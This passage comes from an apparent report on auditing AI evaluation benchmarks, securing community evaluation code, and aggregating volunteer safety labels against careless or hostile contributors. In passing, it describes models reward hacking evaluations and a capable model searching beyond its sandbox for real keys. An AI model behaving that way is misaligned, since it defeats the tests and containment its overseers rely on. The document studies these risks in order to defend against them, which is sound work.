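The second stage dealt with items that seemed faulty but repairable. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and models suggested others. Internal experts then chose or combined these corrections, trying to preserve what each question was meant to test, and produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 went into an "uncertain" set, with notes on what kind of specialist might resolve them.

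Only 27% of the test passed unchanged, but this doesn't mean the other 73% was faulty. Some revised items had a fault only in the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score. The repair stage also covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so questions in the humanities and some other fields could be marked uncertain because the auditors had no reliable way to check them.

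Zhai and colleagues sorted the faults into 19 categories: five for problems, ten for rationales and four for answers. Problems could be ambiguous, contain false information, omit something essential, conflict with accepted theory or have garbled notation. Answers could be incorrect, incomplete, too vague to check or badly formatted. Incorrectness accounted for most of the faults in answers, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. One medical reference answer placed the cause of a complete paralysis of an eye-movement nerve in the wrong part of the brainstem.

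The corrections raised models' scores by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points overall and by 30 to 40 points on items whose problem or answer had been wrong. The scores below are the percentages of text-only questions that models answered correctly.

| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Faulty items, original | Faulty items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 48 | 19 | 49 |
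| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 47 | 20 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 43 | 14 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 39 | 14 | 48 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30 | 38 | 14 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 36 | 8 | 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20 | 29 | 8 | 43 |

The corrections broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the models unchanged. Errors that affect every model in a similar way distort the scores more than the ranking, and safety evaluations often depend on the scores. If a test of dangerous biological knowledge had the same faults, evaluators would underestimate what a model knew and might release it with weaker safeguards.

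These results also give another estimate of the error rate. If scores on unchanged questions stayed the same, the share of faulty items is the overall rise divided by the rise on those items. For GPT-5.2 this is 9.95 divided by 38.04, or 26%, and the estimates from the other models range from 24% to 29%. These are well above the makers' figure of 15.4% for the public questions, although some of the corrections will have fixed unclear wording or notation instead of a wrong answer.

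The corrections may have gone slightly too far in the models' favour. Every model did better on the repaired items than on the corrected test as a whole. The repaired questions may have been easier, and survived the original filter mainly because their reference answers were wrong. Alternatively, because models helped to propose the repairs, the experts may have been drawn towards answers that models tend to give. The auditors tried to prevent this by not accepting agreement among models as proof of correctness, but only a new panel of experts working without AI suggestions could measure how well they succeeded.

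Models may still be useful for choosing which questions experts should check. When the auditors repaired a faulty problem statement, models' stated confidence in their answers rose by about 2 to 11 points, so unusually low confidence may be a sign of a badly written question. A question is also worth checking when a model is highly confident in an answer that contradicts the reference. A project could flag both kinds of question before release, much as Snapshot Serengeti could use disagreement among volunteers to select photographs for experts.

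### Reviewing evaluations that arrive as code

Contributors to Inspect Evals often submit code that runs a test somebody else designed, so a mistake can come from the original questions or from the code. The collection held more than 120 evaluations by May 2026.

Much of the early work came from organised groups of volunteers. According to Abbas and colleagues, one manager supervised five to ten engineers for five weeks. Each volunteer wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed before coding began, and volunteers later worked in pairs to check each other's code. Automatic tests covered the basic functions. Reviewers also read records of test runs to check that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks, because a broken tool can make a capable model look incapable.

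The maintainers then ran a leading model on part of the evaluation and compared its score with the published one. They investigated differences of more than 5%, which were fairly common because researchers often don't publish their exact settings. To save money, contributors often used a random subset that cost no more than $100 or covered 10% to 20% of the data.

A subset of that size can detect only large mistakes. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, a model's true score is 50%, and a contributor runs 100 of them. Even if the code is perfect, chance will move the result by more than five percentage points about three times in ten. Code that shifts scores by five points will pass about half the time. Abbas and colleagues recognise that small subsets introduce noise and can miss rare but important cases.

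Some faults did get through, according to *Inspect Evals*, a funding proposal the maintainers posted on the charitable funding site Manifund in autumn 2025. They had collected detailed feedback from eight staff at the British and American government AI testing institutes, and reported that users did not fully trust the code and were repeating the quality checks themselves. The problems included crashes, badly configured tools and undetected reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. The maintainers expected to have about a third less engineering time than they needed to answer contributors promptly. A funding request is likely to emphasise a shortage, but the institutes' own staff described the duplicated checks.

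### From a shared collection to a register

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals switched to a register of outside code. Authors now keep their code in their own public repositories and submit a short file that points to it. Besides the effort of checking every submission, the maintainers had faced the problem that two evaluations in one collection could require incompatible versions of the same software package. Users install each evaluation in the register separately, so an update to one can't break another.

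The pointer must name a commit, an exact saved version of the code. If the author changes the code later, users of the register still get the old version until somebody submits an update. This lets two laboratories confirm that they ran the same version and prevents an author from quietly replacing an approved one.

Automatic checks confirm that the version exists and that the entry is formatted correctly. For new listings and important changes, Anthropic's model Claude also checks whether the code appears able to run, matches its description, and contains dangers such as password-stealing software. The project's standards for validity and scoring are now only recommendations. The maintainers plan to publish quality information with each listing so users can judge for themselves.

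The maintainers also accept changes to the code they still host only from pre-approved contributors. A notice of this restriction already appeared in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released in September. The notice gives no reason. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still welcomes bug fixes from the community, so one of the two documents seems to be out of date. The guide also requires a person to review and test any AI-written code before submitting it. A shortage of reviewers and a growing supply of AI-written code are both plausible reasons for the restriction, but this is a guess.

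Almost anyone can now get an evaluation listed, while far fewer people can alter the shared code that many laboratories already use. This is sensible because a fault in the shared code would spread further than a fault in one listing. But a listing is not an endorsement, so a laboratory that uses a listed evaluation to decide whether a model is safe to release should do its own check of the scoring. If possible, it should also share the results so that other laboratories don't have to repeat the work.

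### The risk of running outsiders' code

Bad questions can distort a score, and malicious code can also attack the computer running the evaluation, which may hold passwords, access keys and unpublished results.

Evaluators often test a model inside an isolated environment called a sandbox, which the UK AI Security Institute says limits the model's access to external systems and data. But the sandbox doesn't necessarily restrict the evaluation's own code, which usually starts outside it. Inspect Evals' *Security Audit*, a checklist for AI-assisted reviews of outsiders' evaluations, warns that code running during installation or loading has the user's privileges. An attack could therefore succeed before the test begins.

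Under the checklist, the reviewer reads the code without running it and looks for dangers including weak sandboxes, exposed passwords and files that the evaluation downloads from elsewhere. Those files can change even when the code is pinned to a fixed version. Inspect Evals asks authors to pin the files too, but none of the checks listed in the register's guide confirms that they do.

An honest design mistake can also create a security risk. The checklist gives the example of a test that asks a model to find a secret key that nobody put in the sandbox. A capable model that fails to find the key may start looking for real keys outside it. Reviewers who consider only whether the author is trustworthy would miss this risk.

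Under the checklist, one serious finding is enough to classify an evaluation as unsafe. The reviewer must also list any unexamined files, because finding nothing bad is weak evidence of safety if most of the material went unread. This is also a good rule for audits of questions and labels.

### Finding an error without finding a motive

Auditors found hundreds of faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam, but a wrong reference answer or label does not show why it was submitted. The person who wrote the ampoule question probably trusted a misleading slide, but a saboteur, or someone who suspected the answer was wrong and hoped to win a prize, could have submitted the same question with the same source.

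Grouping the errors by contributor would provide better evidence. If 20% of all questions are faulty and errors are independent, the chance that all ten of a contributor's questions are faulty is about one in ten million. Such a record would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove hostility, because one misunderstanding about a specialised subject could cause all ten errors. Investigators would need further evidence, such as messages between accounts, identical errors from people who claim to be unconnected, or a clear benefit to one company's model.

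Audits of this kind also need a reference to check each item against, such as a textbook, a calculation or a published experiment. Checking answers this way does little to detect benchmarks built to carry backdoors, because every answer in them may be correct.

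## Statistical models for combining honest but unreliable judgments

Most safety labels have no outside reference that an auditor could check them against. The alternative is to infer from the labels themselves which ones are probably right and which contributors to trust. Most methods for this assume that contributors are honest or at worst lazy, and people who lie strategically can defeat several of them.

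### Why a panel beats one volunteer

In the invented project, a majority vote of five volunteers decides each response. Suppose that each volunteer is right 85% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² = 0.1382
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 = 0.3915
- all five right: 0.85⁵ = 0.4437

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which volunteers are right. The total, 0.973, is the probability that the panel is right.

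Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes conditional independence, which means that among responses with the same true label, one volunteer's answer doesn't help predict another's. The assumption fails if some responses are harder than others. Suppose volunteers are right 90% of the time on most responses but only 40% of the time on one response in ten, where the danger is easy to overlook. Their average is still 85%, but a panel of five is now right only 92.4% of the time. A panel of 25 does slightly worse, at 91.5%, because a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer on the harder responses. Snapshot Serengeti's difficult photographs probably had a similar effect.

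A majority vote also gives every judge equal weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that this is the best possible rule when independent judges are all equally accurate. When their accuracy differs, the best weight for a judge of accuracy x is ln(x / (1 − x)), provided that the two possible labels are equally common and each judge is as accurate on one as on the other. A volunteer who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the more accurate volunteer outvotes three of the less accurate ones but loses to four. Somebody who guesses at random gets a weight of zero.

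### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A project rarely knows how accurate its volunteers are. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the accuracy of people who compile patient records, even when nobody knows the true answers. Its model is still the standard starting point.

It describes each volunteer by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the volunteer gives each answer for each true label. Here is one for a careful volunteer, A:

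| True label | A says "unsafe" | A says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Safe | 0.02 | 0.98 |

A catches 90% of unsafe responses (a sensitivity of 0.90) and correctly passes 98% of safe ones (a specificity of 0.98). A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

The likelihood is the probability of seeing exactly the labels that the project collected:

L = Πᵢ Σ_c p(c) Π_w e_w(yᵢw | c)

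Here p(c) is the share of items whose true label is c, yᵢw is the label that volunteer w gave item i, and e_w(yᵢw | c) is the entry in w's confusion matrix for giving that label when the true label is c. For each item, the formula multiplies the volunteers' entries together, which assumes conditional independence. It then sums over the possible true labels and multiplies the results across items.

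The project looks for the shares and matrices that maximise L. It needs the true labels to measure how reliable the volunteers are, but inferring those labels depends on that same reliability. Expectation-maximisation (EM) therefore alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the shares and matrices, usually starting from the vote shares.

1. The expectation step treats the current matrices as correct and calculates the probability of each true label for each item:
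   qᵢ(c) = p(c) Π_w e_w(yᵢw | c), divided by the sum of the same expression over all labels.
2. The maximisation step treats those probabilities as correct and recalculates the matrices. An item that is 70% likely to be unsafe counts as 0.7 of an unsafe item. If a volunteer's items add up to 5 unsafe ones by this count, and the volunteer flagged 4 of those 5, the new sensitivity is 0.8. The new p(c) is the average of qᵢ(c) over all items.

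The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". It never lowers the likelihood, though it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The project also cannot tell from the labels alone whether everybody has "safe" and "unsafe" the wrong way round, because swapping the meanings throughout leaves the likelihood unchanged. It starts from the vote shares, and so in effect assumes that most people are right more often than wrong.

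### One response, worked through

Suppose that 10% of responses are unsafe and three volunteers have judged a particular response. Volunteer A, from the table above, says "unsafe". Volunteers B and C, who each have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80, both say "safe".

- If the response is unsafe: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0144
- If it is safe: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.01152

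The posterior probability (the probability given the labels) that the response is unsafe is 0.0144 / (0.0144 + 0.01152) = 0.56. The model therefore labels the response "unsafe", as A did, despite the majority vote for "safe". A's answer is 45 times as likely for an unsafe response as for a safe one, while B's and C's answers are each only twice as likely for a safe response as for an unsafe one.

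The result depends heavily on A's record. If A's specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.98, the posterior would drop to 0.33 and the majority's label would be chosen. Each volunteer in the invented project labels 50 responses, about 45 of them safe, so a specificity of 0.98 means about one false alarm and 0.95 means about two. Sensitivity would be estimated from only about five unsafe responses. These are too few labels for any calculation to distinguish volunteers reliably.

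One remedy is a hierarchical model, which pulls the estimates for each volunteer towards the group average until there is enough evidence that the volunteer differs from it. Another is to have fewer people each label more responses, although OpenAssistant's experience with power users is a reason not to depend on too few.

### Difficulty, spamming and gold questions

In the Dawid-Skene model, a mistake on a very hard item counts against a volunteer as much as a mistake on an easy one. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced in 2009, also estimates each item's difficulty:

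probability that a label is correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

The volunteer's ability is α, and β is higher for easier items. A volunteer with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 62% of the time when β is 0.25. A volunteer with a negative α tends to give the opposite of the right answer, perhaps because they misread the instructions, so the model reverses their labels.

Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD in a simulation with 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half of them hard. All labellers were right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad labellers 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the images wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but a majority vote would then almost never fail. The ratio was presumably the other way round, which would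 mean GLAD did well by finding the few good labellers among many bad ones.

In a test on real data, 20 paid workers judged whether the people in 160 photographs were smiling from enjoyment or out of politeness. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for majority voting, a difference of ten photographs.

However, GLAD cannot model responses deceptive enough to mislead most competent people, because under its formula anyone with positive ability is right at least half the time on every item.

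*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a model, MACE, for handling people who click without reading. It assumes that for each label, a volunteer either gives the true answer or "spams", answering from a personal habit unrelated to the item. The model estimates how often each volunteer spams and what they click when they do. If a volunteer spams 40% of the time and clicks "safe" in 90% of those cases, their "safe" label is only 2.7 times as likely for a safe response as for an unsafe one. Their "unsafe" label is 16 times as likely for an unsafe response as for a safe one, because they rarely click it out of habit. Excluding this volunteer would therefore discard useful warnings.

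All of these models can use gold questions. Whitehill and colleagues describe "clamping" an item whose answer is certain, or fixing its label in the expectation step so that it helps to measure the volunteers' reliability. A few clamped items also keep the model from swapping "safe" and "unsafe". But a short test gives only a rough estimate of one person's accuracy. If a volunteer gets nine out of ten gold questions right, a 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 56% to nearly 100%.

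A project can learn more about volunteers' sensitivity from the same number of gold questions by using unsafe responses for many of them. Ten unsafe gold questions per volunteer would triple that evidence in the invented project. The staff would then have to leave those questions out when estimating how common unsafe responses are.

### When a more elaborate model is worth using

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, used simulated annotators to compare three rules for combining labels. A simple running reliability score for each annotator barely improved on majority voting, while Dawid-Skene was clearly better. Classifiers trained on the combined labels showed the same difference. But simulated annotators make only the kinds of mistake their designer thought of.

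*IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a comparison on real judgments. Three language models judged whether passages from company accounts met particular accounting rules, answering "complied", "not complied" or "not applicable". The researchers tested 11 ways of combining these answers on 8,837 cases where the models disagreed, using human labels as the reference. The table shows some of the results. The F1 score for a label combines how many of its cases a method finds with how often the method is right when it uses that label. Weighted F1 averages these scores according to how common each label is.

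| Method | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 18.3% | 0.095 |
| Majority vote | 64.1% | 0.671 |
| Dawid-Skene | 64.1% | 0.671 |
| GLAD | 64.2% | 0.671 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 73.7% | 0.713 |
| CROWDLAB (votes plus a classifier) | 79.1% | 0.720 |
| MACE | 74.8% | 0.722 |
| Classifier trained on human labels | 82.4% | 0.817 |

GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" in 95.5% of these cases, which made the majority vote perform worse than the best single model. Dawid-Skene should in principle correct such a bias, but here it did no better than the majority vote. Akasukpe and colleagues explain that three judges provide too little information to estimate a nine-entry matrix for each. MACE, which they say uses one reliability number per judge, did better.

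The gaps between MACE, CROWDLAB and Gemini are too small to mean much, since most cases had only one human label and analysts agreed on just 65.8% of a sample that several of them judged. CROWDLAB had the best accuracy of the 11 methods but scored zero on "not complied", the finding an auditor most needs. A safety project that chooses its method by overall accuracy could likewise pick one that misses the most important cases.

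The trained classifier did best by a wide margin because it also took the passages as input and could learn which models were reliable on which kinds of text. But it needed thousands of human labels for training. For a volunteer project, the extra complexity seems most likely to be worthwhile when people differ a lot in skill, each has labelled many items, and each item has more than a handful of labels. Otherwise a majority vote or a simple model such as MACE is a sensible default.

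### Whether the probabilities mean what they appear to mean

A posterior of 0.56 is useful for deciding which responses to send to an expert only if the method that produced it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on 39 datasets labelled by people in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.0 percentage points for majority voting, 13.6 for Dawid-Skene and 13.7 for GLAD.

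Majority voting was underconfident when the researchers read the vote share as a probability. For example, when two labels are equally common and five independent volunteers are each right 85% of the time, a four-to-one majority is right 99.5% of the time, although its vote share is only 80%. Dawid-Skene and GLAD were overconfident, probably in part because they multiply the evidence from each volunteer as if it were independent, so they treat several people making the same mistake as strong confirmation.

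The usual correction is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 2, for example, turns 0.99 into 0.91. Temperature scaling reduced the gap to 5.9 points for Dawid-Skene and 6.1 for GLAD, but only to 10.6 for majority voting. It does not change which label is most probable, and choosing the temperature requires some known answers, which an expert-verified sample can supply. Without such a sample, a project that sends experts only the responses below 95% confidence will probably miss many of Dawid-Skene's high-confidence mistakes.

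### Rewarding honest answers that nobody can check

All these models take the labels as given. Peer prediction tries to improve the labels by comparing each volunteer's answers with those of other volunteers and scoring them so that careful, honest answers score highest, even when nobody knows the correct answers.

The simplest version, output agreement, rewards people for matching a peer. It can easily reward careless volunteers more than honest ones. Suppose that 10% of responses are unsafe and two honest volunteers are each right 85% of the time. They match on 74.5% of responses. Someone who always clicks "safe" without reading matches an honest volunteer on 78%, because honest volunteers choose "safe" that often.

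*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to fix this. The correlated agreement method estimates how often answers would match anyway, by comparing one person's answer on one item with the peer's answer on a different item, and subtracts that rate. In the example, honest volunteers match on 65.7% of these mismatched pairs, so their score is 74.5 − 65.7 = 8.8 points. The person who always clicks "safe" scores 78 − 78 = 0. The peer truth serum divides the reward for each match by that answer's overall share, so matching on a rare answer earns more. Honest volunteers then earn 1.26 per response on average, and anyone who always gives the same answer earns 1.00.

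These guarantees assume that everyone else is honest, that the questions are similar and that people care about their average score. Zhang and colleagues point out that the last assumption fails when there is a bonus for passing a threshold. Under the peer truth serum, always giving the rarest answer lowers a person's average but raises their chance of the maximum score on a question. Leaderboards and badges, which many volunteer projects use, could encourage this gamble. Turning scores into lottery tickets removes the incentive but makes the rewards less sensitive to effort. No version of the scoring can show whether peers agree because they understood the response or because they all judged it by its length.

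The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, works on a single question. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score rewards accurate predictions and "surprisingly common" answers, which are those given more often than people predicted. If 30% say a response is unsafe but people predicted 15%, an "unsafe" answer scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 and a "safe" answer scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19.

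The idea is that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. Honesty is then the best strategy if the group is large and everyone starts from the same background beliefs and updates them rationally. But volunteers from different countries may well start from different beliefs about what is safe.

A related rule chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one given more often than predicted, even if most people chose another. This could select the correct answer when only a few volunteers recognise a drug's slang name and they expect most others to miss it. Ai and colleagues note that the rule has beaten majority voting in many studies of people. However, they prove that it offers no advantage in their model of independent language models, where the predictions come from past answers. The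 rule is most promising when the majority is predictably wrong, which a project may not know in advance.

### When volunteers consult the same chatbot

A volunteer can now paste a response into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Suppose the chatbot is right 85% of the time, the same as an unaided volunteer. If two of the five panel members copy it, the panel's accuracy drops from 97.3% to 93.9%. If three copy it, they always form a majority, so the panel's accuracy drops to 85%. Dawid-Skene could make matters worse by rating the three copyists as the most reliable members, since they always agree with the majority.

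Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE* that language models used as judges share preferences for things like long answers or a certain style, so majority voting and averaging can bring little benefit or even amplify mistakes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) measured the gain from accounting for these correlations in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. Six models judged whether online comments were toxic. A plain majority vote was right 69% of the time and a weighted vote 72%. A method that also estimated how strongly each pair of models tended to agree, separately for toxic and harmless comments, reached 79%. It also did best on two other tasks, judging the relevance of passages and the accuracy of summaries.

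The reference answers for toxicity were human majority votes, so the 79% measures agreement with those votes. The researchers also chose equal numbers of comments from four levels of disagreement among people, which made the task harder than usual.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges does not always eliminate errors. In their model, each judge is better than chance, but on some items all of them tend to be wrong together. If half the items are unsafe and this happens on 20% of those, a rule that assumes the judges are independent will still get 10% of all items wrong, even with an unlimited number of judges. A rule that uses the true pattern of correlations can avoid nearly all these errors, but a real project would have to estimate that pattern from data.

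This is feasible for six models that judge every item but much harder for volunteers. The invented project has 499,500 possible pairs of volunteers, and its 10,000 panels contain only 100,000 pairs, so most pairs never label the same response. The project could instead run several popular chatbots on every response and look for volunteers who share one chatbot's mistakes on gold questions. Out of 50 such questions, two independent people who are each right 85% of the time would both be wrong on about one, while two people copying a chatbot with the same accuracy would both be wrong on seven or eight. Deceptive questions would lead independent people to share more mistakes, so a match doesn't prove copying, but it is a reason to ask the volunteer.

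The labels may give no other sign that a machine produced them. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a language model and measured whether the group's level of agreement changed. For film ratings, agreement was statistically equivalent with and without the model (p = 0.004, where a low value indicates equivalence). For judgments of political claims, the test did not establish equivalence (p = 0.155), but this does not show that anyone could spot the machine.

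Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and models and people tended to disagree on the same texts. The crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less often than the models did. The three students were the paper's authors, so they may have been unusually careful. Still, a volunteer who copies a good chatbot could look better than one who does the work. Such copying may not make a single label less accurate, but it makes the panel much less independent than its size suggests.

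### When a dissenter is not mistaken

All the reliability models above assume that each item has one true label. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, argues that such models treat people as faulty sensors and mistake differences in values or experience for error. It cites research in which annotators were significantly more likely to flag hate speech that targeted their own racial group.

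This could happen in the worked example. Suppose a volunteer is as good as A at catching responses the majority considers unsafe, but also flags 10 of the 45 that the majority considers safe, because they contain insults most others don't recognise. The model estimates the volunteer's specificity at 0.78, so each "unsafe" label from them multiplies the odds by about 4, compared with 45 for A, and they will lose most disagreements. Removing people who look unreliable has a similar effect, and *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels.

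A project can keep the full distribution of judgments instead of reducing it to a single answer. It can publish the split, and it can also train and test models on the share of people who called a response unsafe. This preserves disagreement, but it also preserves careless judgments, and a company still has to decide whether its chatbot may give the response.

Another reply is to estimate each person's reliability relative to others of similar background and produce a separate answer for each group. This can distinguish a careless member of a minority from one who represents its view. It requires personal information that volunteers may not want to give, and enough people from each group on the same items. If a group makes up 5% of volunteers and the project assigns them at random, only about 2% of five-person panels will include two or more of its members, so the project would have to deliberately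 send relevant responses to members of that group.

Some disagreements that look like differences in values are caused by faulty instructions. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague set of labelling rules increased agreement among people and between people and models. A project can therefore rewrite the instructions, relabel a sample and see which disagreements remain. It can also split a question that mixes facts and values into two. "Is this the correct dose?" has an answer that a reliability model can help to find. "Should a chatbot tell a teenager the dose?" is partly a question about acceptable risk, so the distribution of opinion is more informative than an estimate of who was right.

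## What can be guaranteed when some contributors are hostile

Statistical models that assume mistakes are honest work poorly against a volunteer who wants a particular chatbot to look safe, because that volunteer can choose which responses to mislabel and can coordinate with other accounts.

### How a few hostile seats change a panel

In the invented project, a majority of five volunteers who are each right 85% of the time is right on 97.3% of responses. If one member always votes for the wrong label, at least three of the four honest members must be right:

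4 × 0.85³ × 0.15 + 0.85⁴ = 0.890

With two hostile members, the panel is right only if all three honest members are right, so its accuracy falls to 0.85³, or 61.4%. With three hostile members, the panel is always wrong.

How often hostile volunteers end up on the same panel depends on how the project hands out the work. Suppose that one person controls 100 of the 1,000 accounts. If the project assigns responses at random, the probability that these Sybil accounts hold at least three of the five seats is

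10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

The hostile accounts therefore control about 86 of the 10,000 responses. If volunteers can choose what they label, the accounts can coordinate to label the same responses. They have 5,000 labels and need three per response, so they can control 1,666 responses if they claim their places on those responses before other volunteers do.

| Sybil accounts out of 1,000 | Responses controlled, random assignment | Responses controlled, free choice |
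|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 833 |
| 100 | 86 | 1,666 |
| 200 | 579 | 3,333 |
| 300 | 1,631 | 5,000 |

When contributors can choose which responses to label, an attacker can also concentrate on the ones that matter most. If 100 responses are especially dangerous, six accounts with 50 labels each are enough to get all of them labelled "safe". Under random assignment, even 100 accounts would control only about one of the 100 on average.

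Without the limit of 50 labels per account, three accounts could control as many responses as they had time to label. But the limit only forces an attacker to open more accounts, so it helps little if accounts are easy to open. If volunteers can skip responses freely, they can wait for the ones they want, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. The project could count skipped responses towards the limit.

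If the Sybil accounts voted wrongly every time, the panels would get about 880 responses wrong instead of about 270, mostly because one or two hostile votes would combine with honest mistakes. But the accounts would then be conspicuous. If they instead coordinate and lie only where they hold a majority, each account lies on fewer than three of its 50 labels. An account that would otherwise be 85% accurate drops to about 81%, and 50 labels are far too few to detect the difference.

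Random assignment gives less protection when a response needs volunteers with particular knowledge, because a few Sybils can make up a large share of the small pool that qualifies. If 40 accounts claim to read Swahili and ten of them are Sybils, the Sybils will hold a majority on about 9% of the Swahili panels. The project should check people more carefully before admitting them to such a small pool.

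### Larger panels and trimmed votes

Increasing each panel from five seats to 11 would reduce the number of responses the 100 Sybil accounts control to about three, but it would raise the number of labels needed from 50,000 to 110,000. The gain in accuracy from a larger panel also depends on honest volunteers making independent mistakes.

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, drop that assumption. They study a single yes-or-no question on which nobody has a track record, and they allow the honest experts' information to be correlated in any way. When up to k experts are hostile, their rule discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. They prove that, if the hostile share is small enough, this rule minimises the worst-case loss compared with an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are related. That worst-case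 loss depends on the share of hostile experts, not their number, so by this measure a panel of 50 with five hostile members is no safer than a panel of ten with one.

Trimming doesn't help a five-person panel choose between "safe" and "unsafe", because dropping one vote from each end can't change which label has the majority. It is more useful for numerical ratings, where one extreme score can skew the average.

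### When most contributors are hostile

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that a project can find most of its good items even if most of its raters are hostile, provided the manager also judges some items. In their model, at least a fraction α of the raters is reliable. The rest can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The manager wants the best fraction β of the items and accepts a selection whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most ε below that of the true best set.

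With equal numbers of raters and items, the method succeeds with at least 99% probability if

- each rater judges on the order of 1 / (βα³ε⁴) items, and
- the manager judges on the order of log(1 / αβε) / (βε²) items.

"On the order of" hides constant multipliers. Neither expression contains the number of items, so nobody's workload grows when items and raters increase together.

Suppose the invented project wants to find the 1,000 most dangerous of its 10,000 responses (β = 0.1) and will accept 100 wrong choices among them (ε = 0.1), and that 90% of its volunteers are reliable. The project has ten responses per volunteer, which multiplies each volunteer's work by ten. If the formulas' hidden constants were all one, the manager would have to judge about 4,700 responses, and each volunteer about 1.4 million.

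The theorem gives this project no usable guarantee because only 10,000 responses exist. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number of ratings per worker can probably be reduced, but the number the manager must make is already close to the minimum in some cases. If the reliable share fell from 90% to 30%, each volunteer would have to make 27 times as many ratings, but the manager would have to make only about a quarter more. The theorem is most useful as a proof that a fairly small amount of trusted judgment can make up for a hostile majority.

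The manager's ratings are essential when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Suppose that 30% are reliable and the hostile raters form two more groups of the same size. Each hostile group rates exactly as the reliable raters do, but as if someone had shuffled the list of items. All three groups are equally consistent, and nobody can tell from their ratings alone which group is reliable. The manager can identify the reliable group by comparing each group's ratings with the manager's own.

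The proof builds on this idea of finding groups and then checking them.

1. Imagine a complete table that shows which items each rater considers the best. Reliable raters roughly agree, so their rows are nearly identical. If they make up 30% of the total, there can be at most three separate groups of that size.
2. The real table is mostly empty, and two raters often have no items in common. Under random assignment, this would be true of nearly 80% of pairs in the invented project. The method therefore fills in the whole table at once, looking for a version that fits the ratings but contains only a few underlying patterns. This averages out individual mistakes.
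3. Each row can mark only a fixed number of items as the best. Otherwise a spammer who gave top marks to half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who praised a tenth of them.
4. Hostile raters can still affect the honest rows, because the limit on patterns applies to the whole table. The hardest part of the proof shows that this influence is small.
5. The manager scores every row against their own ratings, and the method combines the rows that score best into a final selection.

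A volunteer project would probably violate several of the theorem's assumptions. Assignment must be random, and reliable raters must make independent errors, which they won't if several of them copy the same chatbot. Reliable raters must also rank items roughly as the manager does. Somebody who matches the manager on only 60% of yes-or-no judgments can meet this requirement, although the guarantee becomes weaker. However, an honest volunteer who recognises insults that the manager misses could fail it.

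Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only average quality. The 100 wrong choices it allows could include every response the attacker cares about. For a safety project, this may be a bigger problem than the impractical number of ratings.

### Finding accounts that don't fit the pattern

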